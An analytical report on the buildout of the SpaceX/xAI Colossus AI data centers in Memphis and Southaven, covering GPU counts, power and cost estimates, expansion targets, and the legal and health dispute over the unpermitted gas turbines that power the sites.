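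## The size of the buildout in chips, megawatts and buildings

In October 2025, Colossus 2 had 110,000 GPUs running in a single warehouse. By late September 2026, Musk put the number at 550,000, and SpaceX was about to start up another 220,000. Chips aren't visible from outside a building, so independent estimates rely largely on the cooling and power equipment around it.

### Three stages at Colossus 2

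In its prospectus, SpaceX divided the growth of Colossus 2 into three stages. It brought a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s online in 91 days. It then took 64 days to bring online a second cluster of 110,000 GB300s, which contain a newer version of the same GPU. The third stage, unfinished when SpaceX filed the prospectus, was to add at least 220,000 GB300s.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches each stage to a date. The last three columns are running totals for the whole complex:

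| Date | GPUs added | Power added, according to SpaceX | H100-equivalents | IT power | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 110,000 GB200s | 210 MW | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 6, 2026 | 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 15, 2026 | At least 220,000 GB300s | Over 400 MW | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| February 25, 2027 (projected) | Third building | – | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

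Epoch AI counts each GB300, like each GB200, as about 2.5 H100s, so each group of 110,000 GPUs adds 278,000 H100-equivalents. The IT power is higher than the sum of SpaceX's figures because, as Epoch AI reads the prospectus, SpaceX counts only the servers that hold the GPUs. IT power also includes the network and other computing equipment, which adds about 14%, so SpaceX's 210 megawatts become 239.

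SpaceX did not say when the 91 days began. xAI bought the warehouse on March 7, 2025, more than seven months before the date Epoch AI gives for the first cluster. Counting back 91 days from Epoch AI's date gives July 20, so SpaceX probably counted the installation of the equipment but not the earlier work on the site. The 122 days it gives for Colossus 1 cover most of the conversion of the factory. SpaceX was therefore probably comparing part of one project with nearly all of another when it called Colossus 2 "even faster".

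It is just as hard to tell when the 64 days began. If they began when the first cluster came online, the second would have been running by December 22, 2025. But satellite images from January 13 show SpaceX still completing the first large array of fans that would cool it.

Even by the slower dates, Colossus 2 grew from 239 to 946 megawatts in eight months, or almost 90 megawatts a month.

### What satellite images show

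Epoch AI identifies the cooling equipment outside the buildings in satellite images and uses a model to estimate how much heat it can remove. That sets a rough upper limit on the computing equipment inside. In September 2025, Colossus 2 had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts, or 1.7 megawatts each.

Epoch AI relied on the prospectus for the number of GPUs, because the images can't show how many of the racks inside are full. It then checked whether the equipment outside could support that many. In June 2026 it found enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough generating equipment for about 900. Its published estimate of 946 megawatts is higher than both because it is based on SpaceX's GPU figures. The images therefore show that SpaceX's figures were physically possible, to within about 10%, but they don't provide an independent count of the GPUs.

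The dates are uncertain too. Epoch AI lists only five high-resolution images of Colossus 2, so a change it dates to April 6 could have happened weeks earlier. In an analysis of how quickly companies build data centers, it warned that new permits and images may lag behind events. Epoch AI launched its database of these sites in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) because companies disclosed so little about their capacity and progress, and most sites still have no better public source.

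The delay became large in the autumn. On November 6, Epoch AI's *The largest AI data centers by power capacity* still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, the same as in June, although SpaceX had reported two increases in total capacity since the spring. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate to 1,246 megawatts.

### SpaceX's gigawatts

SpaceX reports a different measure to investors, called nameplate compute. Its quarterly report, cited in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), defines this as the number of GPUs installed at the end of the period times their power draw, excluding cooling, electrical losses and other building loads. Installed GPUs count even if they are not running. The measure is unaudited, and no other company uses it.

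SpaceX (2026) gave the figures for June 2025, March 2026 and June 2026 on its August earnings call. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) also reported the June 2026 figure, along with chief financial officer Bret Johnsen's forecast for December. The September 2025 figure is from Cape Fear Advisors.

| Date | Nameplate compute |
|---|---|
| June 30, 2025 | 0.4 GW |
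| September 30, 2025 | 0.6 GW |
| March 31, 2026 | 1.0 GW |
| June 30, 2026 | 1.4 GW |
| September 30, 2026 | 1.7 GW |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | 2.5–3 GW |

These figures cover the whole company, so the comparison has to include Colossus 1, which Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* still puts at 340 megawatts of IT power. Adding the June estimate for Colossus 2 brings the total to 1.286 gigawatts. Subtracting the power for network and other equipment leaves about 1.13 gigawatts for the servers, well below the 1.4 gigawatts SpaceX reported two weeks later.

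A count Musk gave in September explains the difference. He said Colossus 2 was running 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, according to 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026). That is 110,000 more GB300s than the minimum in the prospectus. At the power ratings SpaceX gave in the prospectus, about 1.9 kilowatts for a GB200 and 2 kilowatts for a GB300, the 550,000 GPUs draw 1.09 gigawatts. Colossus 1 adds about 0.3 gigawatts, for a total of 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI's revised estimate of 1,246 megawatts for Colossus 2 also works out to about 1.1 gigawatts for the servers. All three sources agree on about 550,000 GPUs, although SpaceX or Musk supplied two of the figures and may have influenced the third.

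The gap was similar in March. SpaceX's figure was 1.0 gigawatts, while Epoch AI's estimate for April 6 converts to about 0.73 gigawatts for both sites. SpaceX had probably installed part of the third stage by then but not started it up.

The figures match less well for June 2025, when SpaceX's figure was 0.4 gigawatts and Colossus 1 could account for at most 0.3. Either the first GB200s were already in place at Colossus 2, or SpaceX counts some machines outside the two complexes.

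Musk also said in September that SpaceX would bring another 220,000 GB300s online that weekend, which would have added 0.44 gigawatts. Nameplate compute rose by only about 0.3 gigawatts over the quarter, so even allowing for rounding, SpaceX had not installed the full batch by September 30. Two more batches of the same size were to follow by the end of November and the end of December. With all three, SpaceX would have close to the 1.44 million GPUs given in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). All of these GPUs would draw about 2.7 gigawatts, in the middle of Johnsen's range.

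### The claims of January 2026

When xAI announced the Series E, it claimed more than a million H100-equivalents for the two data centers. Epoch AI's estimates for that month are 278,000 for Colossus 2 and 276,000 for Colossus 1, a total of about 554,000, or little more than half of xAI's figure.

xAI may have used a more generous conversion. The two sites had about 140,000 GPUs of the newer Blackwell generation, 110,000 at Colossus 2 and 30,000 at Colossus 1, in addition to 200,000 older ones. To reach a million, each of the newer GPUs would have to count as 5.7 H100s. Treating every GB200 as a module with two GPUs would double the usual value to about 5, which still gives only 907,000. SpaceX's power figures also argue against counting them that way, since a module with two GPUs would draw much more than 1.9 kilowatts.

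A likelier explanation is that xAI counted GPUs it had received or installed but not yet started. At the usual conversion, reaching a million H100-equivalents would take about 287,000 Blackwell GPUs at Colossus 2, which would bring nameplate compute at both sites to just under 0.9 gigawatts. SpaceX reported 0.6 gigawatts at the end of September 2025 and 1.0 at the end of March 2026. If capacity grew at an even pace, it was about 0.8 gigawatts in early January, slightly less than the claim requires. GPUs in storage or on their way to Memphis could have made up the difference.

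So the claim may have been accurate as a count of hardware, but not as a measure of the computing power xAI could use. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites had 832,000 H100-equivalents operating in April and more than a million by mid-June.

The claim that the two Colossus sites were the world's largest AI supercomputers was also doubtful. Neither site had more than 278,000 H100-equivalents running in January, while Amazon's New Carlisle campus had reached 300,000 the previous June. The claim holds only if one adds the two sites together.

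Musk went further on January 17, calling Colossus 2 the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and promising 1.5 gigawatts by April, in a post quoted by 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Satellite images showed only enough cooling for about 350 megawatts. With the power for cooling included at Epoch AI's usual ratio, Colossus 2 would have drawn about 335 megawatts and both data centers together about 810, still less than a gigawatt.

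SpaceX repeated the claim in its prospectus, where it called xAI the first company to deploy a "coherent" gigawatt-scale training cluster, meaning one whose GPUs all work together. But the same document lists 1.0 gigawatt as the total for both data centers, and only 430 megawatts for the two clusters that SpaceX had finished at Colossus 2. Based on SpaceX's installed GPUs, Colossus 2 alone passed a gigawatt around the end of June. At the end of September it had about 1.4 gigawatts, which was most of what Musk had promised but roughly half a year late. Few other companies have added a gigawatt at one site in a year.

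### What $20 billion buys

At Epoch AI's standard figure of about $38 million per megawatt of IT power, including chips, $20 billion would buy about 530 megawatts. That is enough for about 245,000 Blackwell GPUs, or roughly 620,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the first two clusters at Colossus 2. The complex as it stood in June would have cost nearly twice the amount raised in the Series E.

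SpaceX may pay less than that. Cape Fear Advisors divided the AI segment's total capital expenditure through September 2026, $58.8 billion, by the 1.7 gigawatts of nameplate compute then installed, and got about $34.5 billion per gigawatt, which corresponds to $30 million per megawatt of IT power. Including money already spent on unfinished buildings inflates this estimate, while leaving out equipment that SpaceX obtained through leases and other financing, $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, lowers it. At $30 million per megawatt, the Series E would buy about 660 megawatts.

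An early draft of SpaceX's prospectus gave a much lower cost for the first two clusters, $2.7 million per megawatt, or about a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. In the published version, SpaceX wrote only that its construction costs were "considerably lower" than industry benchmarks. The $2.7 million can't include the chips, because a megawatt supplies about 500 GPUs and the figure works out to about $5,400 per GPU, far less than one costs.

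Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. At that rate, SpaceX would need 15 months to recover the cost of both clusters, which Epoch AI estimates at $18.6 billion with chips, before any running costs. Morningstar concluded that SpaceX could recover its investment in AI infrastructure in under a month, but that is true only of the buildings, which cost less than $1.2 billion at the draft figure of $2.7 million per megawatt. Construction is a small share of the spending. Even if SpaceX builds for a quarter of the usual price, it saves only about $8 million on a megawatt that costs $30 million to $38 million.

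### Tennessee and Mississippi

The data centers xAI promised to expand are usually called the Memphis data centers, but a growing part of the complex is in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026), a Russian report based on the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, listed the buildings and the number of GPUs that SpaceX planned for each:

| Site | State | Planned GPUs | What it is |
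|---|---|---|---|
| Macrohard | Tennessee | 330,000 | The original Colossus 2 warehouse on Tulane Road |
| Minihard | Tennessee | 220,000 | A new building close to the state line |
| Macrohardrr | Mississippi | 220,000 | A warehouse in Southaven, announced in January 2026 |
| Gun Range | Mississippi | 420,000 together with Spam | Two new buildings on a former police and fire training ground |
| Spam | Mississippi | – | A warehouse that once stored the canned meat |

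These add up to 1.19 million GPUs, of which 640,000, or 54%, would be in Mississippi. Colossus 1 would bring Tennessee's total to 780,000. SpaceX intends to train models at Gun Range and use Spam for inference. Musk expected Gun Range to open by the end of November and Spam in December.

GPU counts are a better way to compare the two states than the announced sums of money. In January, xAI announced an investment of more than $20 billion in the Southaven warehouse. Two months later it applied for a permit for a $659 million building beside the Tulane Road warehouse. That building is probably Minihard, which is to hold as many GPUs as the Southaven warehouse. The two sums differ thirtyfold because a building permit covers only construction, while the announcement almost certainly included the chips. Epoch AI estimates that 220,000 GB300s and everything they need cost about $17 billion.

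The Southaven announcement came two days after the Series E announcement and was for nearly the same amount, but the $20 billion for Southaven was planned spending, not money xAI had already raised.

Fortune (2026) gave the combined floor area of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 as roughly 2 million square feet, while Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* gave 2.6 million for three buildings on both sides of the state line. The Southaven warehouse would roughly account for the difference. The Colossus 1 factory and the first Colossus 2 warehouse together cover almost 1.8 million square feet, which leaves around 800,000 of the 2.6 million for Southaven.

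SpaceX has built the later sites quickly. In the SemiAnalysis report *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) put the construction of Minihard at about five months and expected Gun Range to take four. Epoch AI saw a half-finished roof on the third building in June and did not expect the building to be complete until February 2027. If Minihard began operating in the autumn, as Musk's schedule suggests, that forecast was several months too late.

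The speed of the buildout has depended partly on bringing workers to the area. EconoTimes, citing Business Insider, reported that an internal email from early October offered employees 20% extra pay for six-week assignments in Memphis or Southaven. SpaceX was also trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to house construction workers, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

Mississippi's environmental regulator alleged that SpaceX started earthworks and construction before the state's stormwater permit covered them. The regulator sought up to $25,000 for each day of violation, or about $6.1 million for three sites, ServerNews reported. SpaceX said it was cooperating. Even the full penalty would be less than the cost of a quarter of a megawatt, so it gives a company building this quickly little reason to wait for permit coverage.

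### Targets for 2027

SpaceX has repeatedly raised its targets. On the August call, it said it expected more than 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and Musk said the total a year later might be "closer to 10 gigawatts of compute than 5". Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) summarized Musk's estimate as up to 10 gigawatts.

When an analyst pressed him, Musk gave a "tentative target" of 20 gigawatts and thought SpaceX would reach about 15 even with delays, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026). Those figures cover power and cooling, which have to be ready before the chips arrive, so they can't be compared directly with the 10 gigawatts of computing equipment.

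In October, Musk said he was "highly confident" of adding 10 gigawatts in 2027 and would be surprised if the total at the end of that year was below 13. He saw a small chance of more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity. Cape Fear Advisors noted that transcripts differ on whether Johnsen's forecast for the end of October was nearly 2 gigawatts or 2.2.

SemiAnalysis has made the most detailed case that the targets are realistic. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, it reviewed possible sites and the gas generators that suppliers could deliver, and expected SpaceX to reach about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. By early November, Knuhtsen and colleagues had counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction and identified more than 9 gigawatts of capacity. They considered 13 gigawatts possible and compared it with everything Google had built since 1999.

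The sites they described include Starbase, SpaceX's rocket complex in Texas, and possibly the grounds of Terafab, the chip factory SpaceX and Tesla are planning in the same state. Much of the growth in 2027 would therefore be far from Memphis.

SemiAnalysis has a good record on this subject, having described Colossus 2 as the first gigawatt data center while much of it was still unbuilt. But it sells its list of sites to subscribers, so others can't readily check it. The identified capacity also falls short of the target. If all of it is additional to the 1.7 gigawatts SpaceX had in September, the total is about 11 gigawatts, and turning suitable land into a working data center still takes a lot of work. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* called the analysts' case doable "if the stars align".

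Growing from 2.5 or 3 gigawatts to 13 in one year would require adding more than 2.5 gigawatts a quarter, about eight times what SpaceX added in the third quarter of 2026. If Johnsen's forecast for December is right, SpaceX will add 0.8 to 1.3 gigawatts in the fourth quarter. Even then, it would have to double or triple its best pace for a year.

Money is a more serious obstacle. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the additions would cost at least $225 billion in 2027, using the most favorable reading of SpaceX's spending forecast, and up to $362 billion at the average cost so far. SemiAnalysis estimated $300 billion to $500 billion, assuming $50 billion per gigawatt. Even the lowest estimate exceeds the $197 billion that analysts surveyed by S&P Global expected SpaceX to spend in 2028. Melissa Otto of S&P Global told Axios that investors increasingly doubted whether AI infrastructure could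 earn a return that matched the cash it needed.

SpaceX would also need an unusual share of Nvidia's production. The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* estimates that the August target alone could take over two million of these next-generation chips. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that chip purchases for the October target would equal 29% to 58% of Nvidia's current annualized revenue, while Nvidia's largest direct customer now accounts for 16%. Fortune reported that Musk told analysts SpaceX had an understanding with Nvidia and would receive "a very significant percentage" of its GPUs in 2027. An understanding is less binding than a contract, and Nvidia's other customers want the same chips.

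Musk's earlier forecasts for Colossus 2 came true late, and the 1.5 gigawatts took about half a year longer than he predicted. A similar delay would move 13 gigawatts to the middle of 2028. That would still be very fast, but SpaceX would have to pay for the chips and buildings for longer before they brought in revenue.

### Rivals' largest sites

Colossus 2 is now the largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracks. The planned sizes in this table are from Epoch AI's November ranking:

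| Data center | Current IT power | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW in early 2027, projected in August |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | – |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | – | 2,263 MW in 2028 |

For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. SpaceX's lead depends on which buildings count as one data center. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they have the same owner or operator and are usually less than 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network connects them. Under that rule, Colossus 2 includes buildings in two states. If SpaceX and Amazon had each spread the same equipment across scattered sites, neither would be in the ranking, but they would have just as much computing power to sell.

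In *Largest AI Data Center*, Cottier expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. After that, Meta's Hyperion and a data center that the developer QTS is building in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, were likely to overtake it. But SpaceX's plans have grown since Epoch AI made this projection. If all 1.19 million GPUs start up on Musk's schedule, Colossus 2 will have about 2,700 megawatts of IT power around the end of 2026, more than Microsoft plans for Fairwater Wisconsin in 2028.

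## How the data centers are powered, and the dispute over the gas turbines

Colossus 2 started up in October 2025 with no electricity from the local utility and still had none in May 2026, according to Cleanview. Its power came from gas turbines about a mile away, on the site of a former Duke Energy power station in Southaven, Mississippi, and xAI sent the electricity across the state line to Memphis.

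Utilities had indicated to Musk's team that supplying grid power to even its first cluster would take years, and in Virginia new data centers wait five years or more. Gaffney, in *SpaceXAI's Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*, cites a Cleanview estimate that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. At that rate, a one-year delay to a 1,000-megawatt site costs at least $10 billion in revenue. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy mobile turbines for about $2 billion. The added revenue would cover that price if the turbines brought 200 megawatts into use a year early.

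### From the gas line to the racks

A gas turbine burns gas to spin a generator, much as a jet engine spins its fan. The turbines in Southaven arrived on trailers. Each has its own gas supply and a line for injecting water, which cools the flame and reduces pollution. Transformers adjust the voltage, and medium-voltage lines carry the electricity to the data center buildings, where other equipment lowers the voltage for the racks. The Colossus 2 warehouse has only a small domestic gas line, so xAI could hardly have put the turbines beside it.

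Large batteries support the turbines, because the GPUs in a training run pause and restart together and demand can jump faster than a turbine can respond. The batteries absorb the difference. Cleanview counted 119 Tesla Megapacks at Colossus 1 in May 2026 and estimated their output at about 120 megawatts. That estimate is probably too low, since the site had 168 Megapacks with a combined output of 324 megawatts a year earlier, and at the same rating 119 would supply about 230 megawatts.

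Colossus 1 also has a grid connection. In May 2025 the city utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, was supplying 150 megawatts, and xAI had asked for another 150. Cleanview concluded from satellite images that a second substation was complete and that the site now gets 300 megawatts from the grid. Twelve turbines add another 198 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 340 megawatts of IT power, which comes to about 475 with cooling, so at full load it still needs nearly all of its turbines as well as the grid. A local company, Seven States Power Corp, is building a 100-megawatt solar project there.

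### The turbines at Colossus 1

xAI had tried the same approach at Colossus 1, and the same opponents had fought it. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), whose lawyers represent several local groups, has published a timeline of the dispute, SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. In August 2024 it asked the Shelby County Health Department for the site's air permits, and the department found none. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines the following January.

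On April 9, 2025, SELC photographed 35 turbines from the air. Memphis Mayor Paul Young said that only 15 were running. SELC went back with a thermal camera on April 24 and found more than 30 in operation. The thermal images show that xAI was not keeping the others as idle spares, but they were taken after Young's statement and don't prove how many were running when he made it.

None of xAI's 35 turbines had a permit in April, because the county did not approve the permit for 15 turbines until July 2. The usual comparison of 35 turbines with 15 permitted therefore understates how many lacked a permit at the time. By that July date, xAI had removed the turbines that the permit would not cover. SELC attributes the removals to a notice threatening to sue, which it sent in June on behalf of the NAACP, the civil rights organization. Cleanview connects them to the new substations, and both probably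 mattered.

The county decided that companies could run temporary turbines without permits. SELC appealed, but in December 2025 the local air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot after a seven-hour hearing. The dismissal left open whether temporary turbines legally need permits, and by then the dispute over xAI's turbines had moved to Mississippi.

### How the Southaven plant grew

An xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought the Duke Energy site in July 2025. The number of temporary turbines there then rose as follows:

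| Date | Temporary turbines | Capacity | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 | – | Project updates |
| December 2025 | 27 | At least 495 MW | Project updates |
| April 2026 | 46 | – | State regulator, after the NAACP had counted 33 |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | About 1,300 MW | Satellite images |
| July 2026 | 69 | About 1,775 MW | State regulator |

The first two counts come from the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the April and May counts from Cleanview, and the last from Gaffney. Court filings gave 57 for mid-May, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing In Fight To Keep Gas*. Outsiders repeatedly undercounted the turbines. In April, for example, the NAACP's photographs showed 33 when there were 46.

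The plant's capacity closely follows the number of chips. Epoch AI's latest estimate for Colossus 2 is 1,246 megawatts of IT power, which comes to about 1,750 megawatts with cooling and other overhead. The turbines could produce almost exactly that much in July. Gaffney compares their output to the needs of 1.4 million homes, or a city more than 60 times the size of Southaven.

### Whether a turbine on a trailer needs a permit

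The Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, leaves most permits to the states. Each state writes a plan, and once the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves it, courts can enforce it as federal law. Under Mississippi's plan, a company that builds a new stationary source of common pollutants needs a permit before construction begins. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons of any one of them a year also needs a stricter permit. To get it, the owner must install the best available pollution controls and show by computer modeling that the plant won't push the area's air pollution past federal limits.

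On July 25, 2025, xAI told Mississippi's Department of Environmental Quality that it planned to start with temporary turbines. Four days later, in a two-paragraph letter, the department replied that the turbines were exempt. It considered them mobile because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and temporary because each would be on site for less than 12 months.

The NAACP disputes both points. Mississippi's plan exempts mobile sources but does not define them, so the NAACP uses the EPA's definition, which covers motor vehicles, nonroad vehicles and nonroad engines. A turbine is not a vehicle of either kind because it neither drives itself nor carries anything. The definition of a nonroad engine excludes any engine covered by the EPA's emission standards for new stationary equipment, which apply to gas turbines of this size. One model in Southaven is almost 100 feet long, weighs more than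 200,000 pounds and stands on a concrete pad.

The NAACP found no exemption in the Act for temporary plants. Mississippi's plan provides for a permit that lets a plant operate in several places, which would be pointless if mobile plants needed no permit.

The EPA made the state's position harder to defend on January 9, 2026, when it revised its standards for gas turbines. In the passages the NAACP quotes, the agency calls a turbine stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability", and adds that it has historically treated portable turbines as stationary sources. A turbine that is stationary under federal rules can hardly be exempt as a mobile source. The quoted passages only classify the turbines, and the need for a permit follows from Mississippi's own plan, though campaigners often describe the revision as a ruling that the turbines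 need permits, as Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* does. Drone footage showed the turbines still running nearly two weeks after the revision.

In March 2026, Mississippi approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines with a combined capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. The permit did not legalize the temporary turbines, because it covers different machines, none of which SpaceX had installed by mid-May. Under Mississippi's rules, a later permit also does not release a company from liability for having built without one. Hundreds of people had attended a public hearing three weeks before the approval, and nobody spoke in favor, according to SELC. The NAACP (2026) complained that the state made its decision on an election day, at a meeting nearly three hours from Southaven.

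SELC appealed the permit in April, arguing that it relied on faulty data that understated the pollution. The state's Permit Board upheld its own earlier decision to grant the permit after a two-day hearing in November, as Ireland reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026).

### The NAACP's lawsuit

The Clean Air Act allows private groups to sue polluters. The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14, 2026, with lawyers from SELC and Earthjustice, another environmental law organization. The groups want the court to stop the turbines until the turbines have permits, require the best available pollution controls, and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In May they asked for a preliminary injunction, which would shut the turbines down while the case continues. xAI replied that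 its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines, according to Cleanview.

The penalties alone would not change SpaceX's plans. The NAACP alleges violations of three sets of rules. If the court counted one violation of each for every day since construction began in August 2025, the penalties would total about $183 million by early December 2026, roughly what the AI segment spent on capital assets in one day that summer. The court could set a higher total, for example by counting each turbine separately. But an injunction would be a far greater threat, because it would stop most of the company's newest chips from running.

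In June the U.S. Department of Justice sided with xAI in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), describing the lawsuit as a threat to national security and citing the military's use of Grok. The lawsuit concerns only Southaven, so Colossus 1 could have kept running, though SpaceX had rented that site to Anthropic in May.

The department argued that enforcing federal law is the executive branch's job and that citizens may only supplement its work. Because the Act lets the government join a citizen suit at any time, the government must, in the department's view, also be able to end one. The department added that any penalties go to the U.S. Treasury, not the NAACP, and that reading the Act to let private groups pursue public fines over the government's objection would raise serious constitutional doubts. This legal argument did not depend on national security or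 on whether the turbines were legal.

The law firm Beveridge & Diamond called the Justice Department's argument novel in *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*. In Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI*, the NAACP's lawyers called it an attempt to let xAI break the law just because the administration allowed it. The weak point in the government's case is that Congress had already given it a way to block a citizen suit, by suing the polluter itself and pursuing the case diligently. The department answered that the president must also be free to decide that nobody should be prosecuted. If that were right, citizen suits would be of little use when the government does not want to act.

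The department had filed its motion without the EPA, an apparent mistake. It added the agency's administrator in July, as Kanu and Wittenberg reported in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (2026). The government was asking the court to end a case that relied partly on the EPA's January rule.

Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the EPA administrator could join the case but could not end it. The government had already appealed in September, treating her delay as a refusal. She called that appeal premature, and the appeals court declined to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department has the power to end the suit. Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against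 xAI*, reported that filing on October 24.

On October 30 Brown also denied xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts, and that the state's letter did not bind the court. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reported that she also rejected the argument that citizen suits are unconstitutional, reasoning that the plaintiffs seek penalties that "redress harm to themselves".

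This takes away xAI's main defense. Brown's finding that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view could still reduce the penalties, because courts consider whether a company acted in good faith. The October 30 decision, the latest reported ruling as of early December 2026, left liability, penalties and the injunction undecided. The court had scheduled a hearing on the injunction for August 24 but postponed it.

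### The agreement to remove the turbines

At the end of July 2026, SpaceX agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines. The agreement is with Mississippi's regulator, as Nguyen reported in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (2026), and the NAACP is not a party to it. Removal was to start as early as August and finish by July 2027, according to the investor platform Webull. Campbell (2026) also reported, in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*, that removal would take a year.

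The schedule conflicts with the state's original condition that each turbine stay less than 12 months. Eighteen were in place by the end of August 2025, so they reached the limit by the end of August 2026. On August 31, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility* (Bennett, 2026) reported that 11 had been powered down. Unless SpaceX had already replaced some of the original machines, at least seven had exceeded the limit. Under the July 2027 deadline, some could remain for almost two years in total.

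SpaceX plans to replace the temporary fleet with the 41 permitted turbines, which it expects to finish in early 2027. The new plant will have a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, less than the fleet it replaces. After cooling, that can support a little under 900 megawatts of IT power, but Colossus 2 already has 1,246 megawatts. If all 1.19 million planned GPUs start up, the complex will need about 3.8 gigawatts, about three times what the permit allows.

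For the rest of the power, SpaceX has ordered five much larger gas turbines, totaling 1.9 gigawatts, from the Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility. As of May 2025, Memphis Light, Gas and Water had studied supplying Colossus 2 with between 260 megawatts and 1.1 gigawatts, but xAI had not made a final request. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that more permits were in progress in Mississippi by November. If none of these sources is ready by July 2027, SpaceX will have to shut down some of its chips or ask the state for more time.

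### Emissions and health

Most of the pollution figures in the dispute are calculations of what the turbines could emit, not measurements of what they did emit. The table gives potential emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the airways and help form smog:

| Turbines | Capacity | Nitrogen oxides per year | Tons per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 27 temporary | 495 MW | 1,733 tons | 3.5 |
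| 33 temporary | – | 2,508 tons | – |
| 41 permanent | About 1,240 MW | Almost 425 tons | 0.3 |

An engineer working for the NAACP calculated the first two figures from manufacturers' specifications. MZX Tech modeled the third for its permit. Per megawatt, the permanent turbines should emit about a tenth as much as the temporary ones. Most of the difference comes from equipment that uses a catalyst to remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, which only the 14 smallest of the 33 temporary turbines had. xAI could therefore have had much cleaner power if it had waited for the permit and the equipment.

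The NAACP called the plant by far the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the Memphis area, ahead of one that emitted 743 tons in a year. That claim compares the plant's potential emissions with the other source's reported emissions. But even if the 27 turbines ran at only 60% of capacity, the low end of Epoch AI's range for data centers, they would emit about 1,040 tons a year and still rank first.

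The NAACP says the same 33 turbines could emit 236 tons of fine particles and 25 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, each year. Fine particles raise the risk of heart and lung disease, and researchers have found no safe level. The American Lung Association gave both counties an F for ozone in 2026, but those grades cover all of the region's pollution and can't show how much the turbines added.

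A study using NASA data, which TIME reported in August 2025, found that nitrogen dioxide around Colossus 1 rose by 3% after xAI arrived, with the worst episodes in late 2024. A before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effect of the turbines from that of traffic or weather. The 3% increase is small, but an average can hide peaks that matter for people with asthma.

In February 2026, SELC, which opposes the Southaven plant, published a study by the consultancy Empower Analytics. The researchers estimated that fine particles from the planned turbines would cause tens of millions of dollars in health damage. Such forecasts are based on estimates of how far particles spread, how many people breathe them, and what the resulting illnesses and early deaths would cost. MZX Tech's modeling gives the concern some support, since it showed that pollution from the permanent plant would exceed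 "significant impact levels" up to 20 kilometers away. Regulators use these levels to decide what needs closer study, so exceeding them does not mean that the air is unsafe.

### Living next to the plant

The nearest homes are half a mile from the turbines, and an elementary school is a mile away. Neighbors began to complain about noise in November 2025, and SELC describes those complaints as the first public sign that the turbines were running. Gaffney, who visited the Colonial Hills neighborhood, compared the sound to a plane that keeps taking off and never leaves. xAI built a $7 million sound wall, but Gaffney found it made little difference.

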